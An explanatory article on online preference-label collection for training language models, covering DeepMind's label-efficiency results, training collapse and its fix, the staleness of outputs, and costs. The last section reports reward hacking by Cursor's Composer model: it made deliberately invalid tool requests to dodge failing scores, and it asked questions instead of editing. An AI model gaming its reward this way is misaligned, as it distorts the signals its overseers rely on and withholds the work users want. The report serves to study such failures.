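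*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that using uncertainty could reduce the number of queries. That work updated the reward model but left the language model fixed. The new experiment updates the language model too, so its next set of answers depends on the previous labels.

### Ten times fewer labels, and a projection of a thousand

Periodic and online collection both did much better than offline collection, and the information-directed method did best. By 20,000 labels, it had reached a win rate against the starting policy that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match.

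By then, the information-directed policy had used about 312 batches of labels, while the periodic method had not finished its first round of 25,600. The main result therefore compares updating hundreds of times with not updating at all. The team didn't test ten batches of 2,000 labels, which a vendor might deliver more easily.

A tenfold saving is unusually large compared with the gains in earlier work, which the paper puts at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) chose pairs by combining the current policy with a reference policy, so that one answer leaned toward what the current policy had come to favor and the other away from it. When they collected labels after each pass through the training data, this reduced the labeling and computing needed by over 40%. As in the DeepMind experiment, a reward model supplied the labels.

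DeepMind's paper also projects that a million labels collected its way would match a billion collected offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation, not a measured result. The team fitted each method's win rate with

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The win rate is 50% at $n = a$ and approaches 100% as labels accumulate, faster if $b$ is larger.

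Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed labels grows as $n$ raised to the ratio of the two methods' values of $b$. If a 50-fold increase in information-directed labels, from 20,000 to a million, raises the offline equivalent 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, the ratio has to be about 2.2. With a ratio of 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold, and with 1.8 it would be about 230-fold.

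No offline run used more than 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount tested. It also assumes that neither method levels off below a 100% win rate, though overoptimization could easily make one of them do so. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels is much better supported.

### Training collapsed despite fresh labels

The team reports that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, meaning that their win rate drops sharply. The team's solution was to add a small positive constant to every training signal. This gave better results than going back to a copy of the policy from before the drop or lowering the learning rate to delay it.

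Normally, the signal for an output is $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the other output in its pair. A positive signal makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The modified signal is

$$p - 0.5 + \epsilon$$

If $p$ is 0.7 for the better output, the two signals are normally $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become $+0.25$ and $-0.15$, so training encourages good outputs a little more than it discourages bad ones. The team calls this an affirmative nudge.

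DeepMind's paper doesn't explain why the nudge works, but research on similar methods suggests a reason. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that a constant of this kind adds a small amount of imitation to the training, which keeps the policy near the outputs it learns from. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also interprets the constant as regularization. The balance between positive and negative examples was also important in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025).

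The constant should average out if a policy trains on a random sample of its own current outputs, but DeepMind's policy picked each token (a word or part of a word) from only its five most likely options. Training also favored the best and worst answers. When training encourages such outputs more than it discourages them, unlikely tokens lose probability, which may have stopped the policy from drifting into nonsense.

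Infrequent feedback could not have caused the collapse, because the reward model was already learning from the current policy's outputs after every 64 labels. The paper doesn't report whether the proxy reward kept rising as the win rate fell, so the policy may have been exploiting the reward model to some extent. But the fix changed only the policy's update rule.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapse that an outdated reward model can't have caused, because a program checked the policy's answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. If the reference policy stayed fixed, the answers could suddenly become very short and performance would fall. Updating the reference along with the policy reduced this risk. DeepMind's penalty also uses a moving reference, a running average of the policy's own recent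 parameters.

A team whose run collapses should therefore check the learning rate, the reference policy and the balance of positive and negative signals before it collects more labels. A few human comparisons can confirm that the policy has gotten worse, but they won't fix an unstable update rule.

### Why a policy learns more from its current outputs

Part of the advantage of online training doesn't require new labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same labels, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. The offline policies learned directly from a fixed set of labeled pairs. The online policies learned from their own current outputs, which were judged by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs.

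On all four datasets, the online policies reached higher peak performance and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They had no extra information about what the simulated human wanted, so the benefit came from training on their own outputs.

Those policies still overoptimized. The smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the labeled pairs, a problem that new labels can fix. DeepMind's 2026 experiment renewed both the outputs and the labels, so its gain over offline collection probably comes from both.

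Tang and colleagues then saved every output from an online run, with its judgments, and trained a new policy on the collection. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on it in random order removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more lowered performance.

The team also had the simulated human label pairs of answers written by the final online policies, which were very good by then. Training the starting policy on these pairs improved it only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better. A label seems to be most useful when it compares answers the policy might write now, so a team can't simply reuse labels from a more advanced model's run.

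However, shuffled data worked about as well as online data when the policies were trained only to imitate the better answer in each pair. Larger policies also lost less from shuffling on two of the three tasks.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how old the outputs can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that generated the training answers to match the current policy. An automatic checker graded the answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed reward model graded the answers to general instructions.

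| Copy updated | Accuracy on mathematics (Math500) | Win rate on instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating every ten steps was almost as good as updating every step. On the instruction data, an interval of 100 steps was too long, as it was about three passes through the same prompts. The safe interval in steps will differ from project to project, but outputs did not need to be perfectly fresh. Neither study delayed human labels, so they give only indirect evidence about how late a label can arrive.

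### The price of frequent updates

Periodic training works better with shorter periods, but each period adds another retraining from scratch. Retraining on all labels $k$ times at even intervals means processing about $(k+1)/2$ times as many labels as training once at the end. With 200,000 labels, that is about 4.5 times as many when retraining every 25,600 labels, and about 1,560 times as many when retraining every 64. The online method avoids this repeated retraining by adjusting the existing models.

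But retraining ten times, once every 2,000 labels, would process 110,000 labels in total, fewer than one offline run on 200,000. If ten rounds captured most of the benefit, a team could save both labels and computing without an online system.

Generating new outputs also takes computing time. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that it took 71.8% of the time in online DPO, while scoring the outputs took 0.1%. Reusing a random half of the old outputs hurt performance. Regenerating only the lowest-scoring outputs worked about as well as regenerating all of them, and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster.

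Waiting is a bigger problem for human labels. If people worked around the clock and returned each of DeepMind's 312 batches within 30 minutes, as OpenAI required in 2019, the waiting would total up to six and a half days. If they returned one batch a week, it would total six years.

At $0.50 per label, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 saves $90,000, or about $290 for each of the 312 batches. The saving disappears if leaving the computers idle during each batch costs more than that. Using fewer labels could still be faster when labelers are slow. At Skywork's pace, the extra 180,000 labels would take more than a year.

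A team could also avoid most of the waiting by letting labels arrive a little late. If it kept ten batches with labelers at all times and each came back after 30 minutes, it would receive 1,280 labels an hour and finish 20,000 in about 16 hours. Each label would be for output from a policy about ten updates old. Tang's and Lanchantin's results suggest that a delay like this might do little harm, but DeepMind didn't try it. Checking the labels before the policy learns from them would still be difficult, as it was for OpenAI in 2019.

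### What a simulated labeler can't test

The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies. If it rated confident answers too highly, a policy that learned to sound confident would have a higher win rate, and a more efficient method would learn this bias sooner. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns to produce answers that the simulator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. An evaluation by people or an independent model would have shown how much of the gain remained under a different judge.

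The simulator's standards also stayed the same throughout. If human labelers' habits shifted, an online system would learn from the change within one batch.

It isn't clear whether people would find the disputed pairs harder to judge, as they did in the robot experiments of *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. The pairs in DeepMind's examples clearly differ in meaning, which should make them easier to judge. But if the networks disagree because both answers are long and technical, a labeler might need much more time for each pair, and the total work would fall by less than the number of labels.

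### New versions every five hours, from real users

The company behind the programming tool Cursor has come close to updating a model continually on feedback from real people. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Collecting reactions, updating the model and testing it takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. It releases a version only if tests show no significant decline.

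The signals include whether the user keeps the model's edit and whether the next message sounds dissatisfied. Nobody is paid to compare answers. The signals are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, and one cycle uses billions of tokens. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the model learns from reactions to its current version or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of overoptimization. They don't report a comparison with slower updates.

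The model still found ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

In another case, the model avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The company was tracking that share, so it noticed the drop and changed the reward. Another five hours of user reactions, scored by the original rule, would have taught the model to edit even less.
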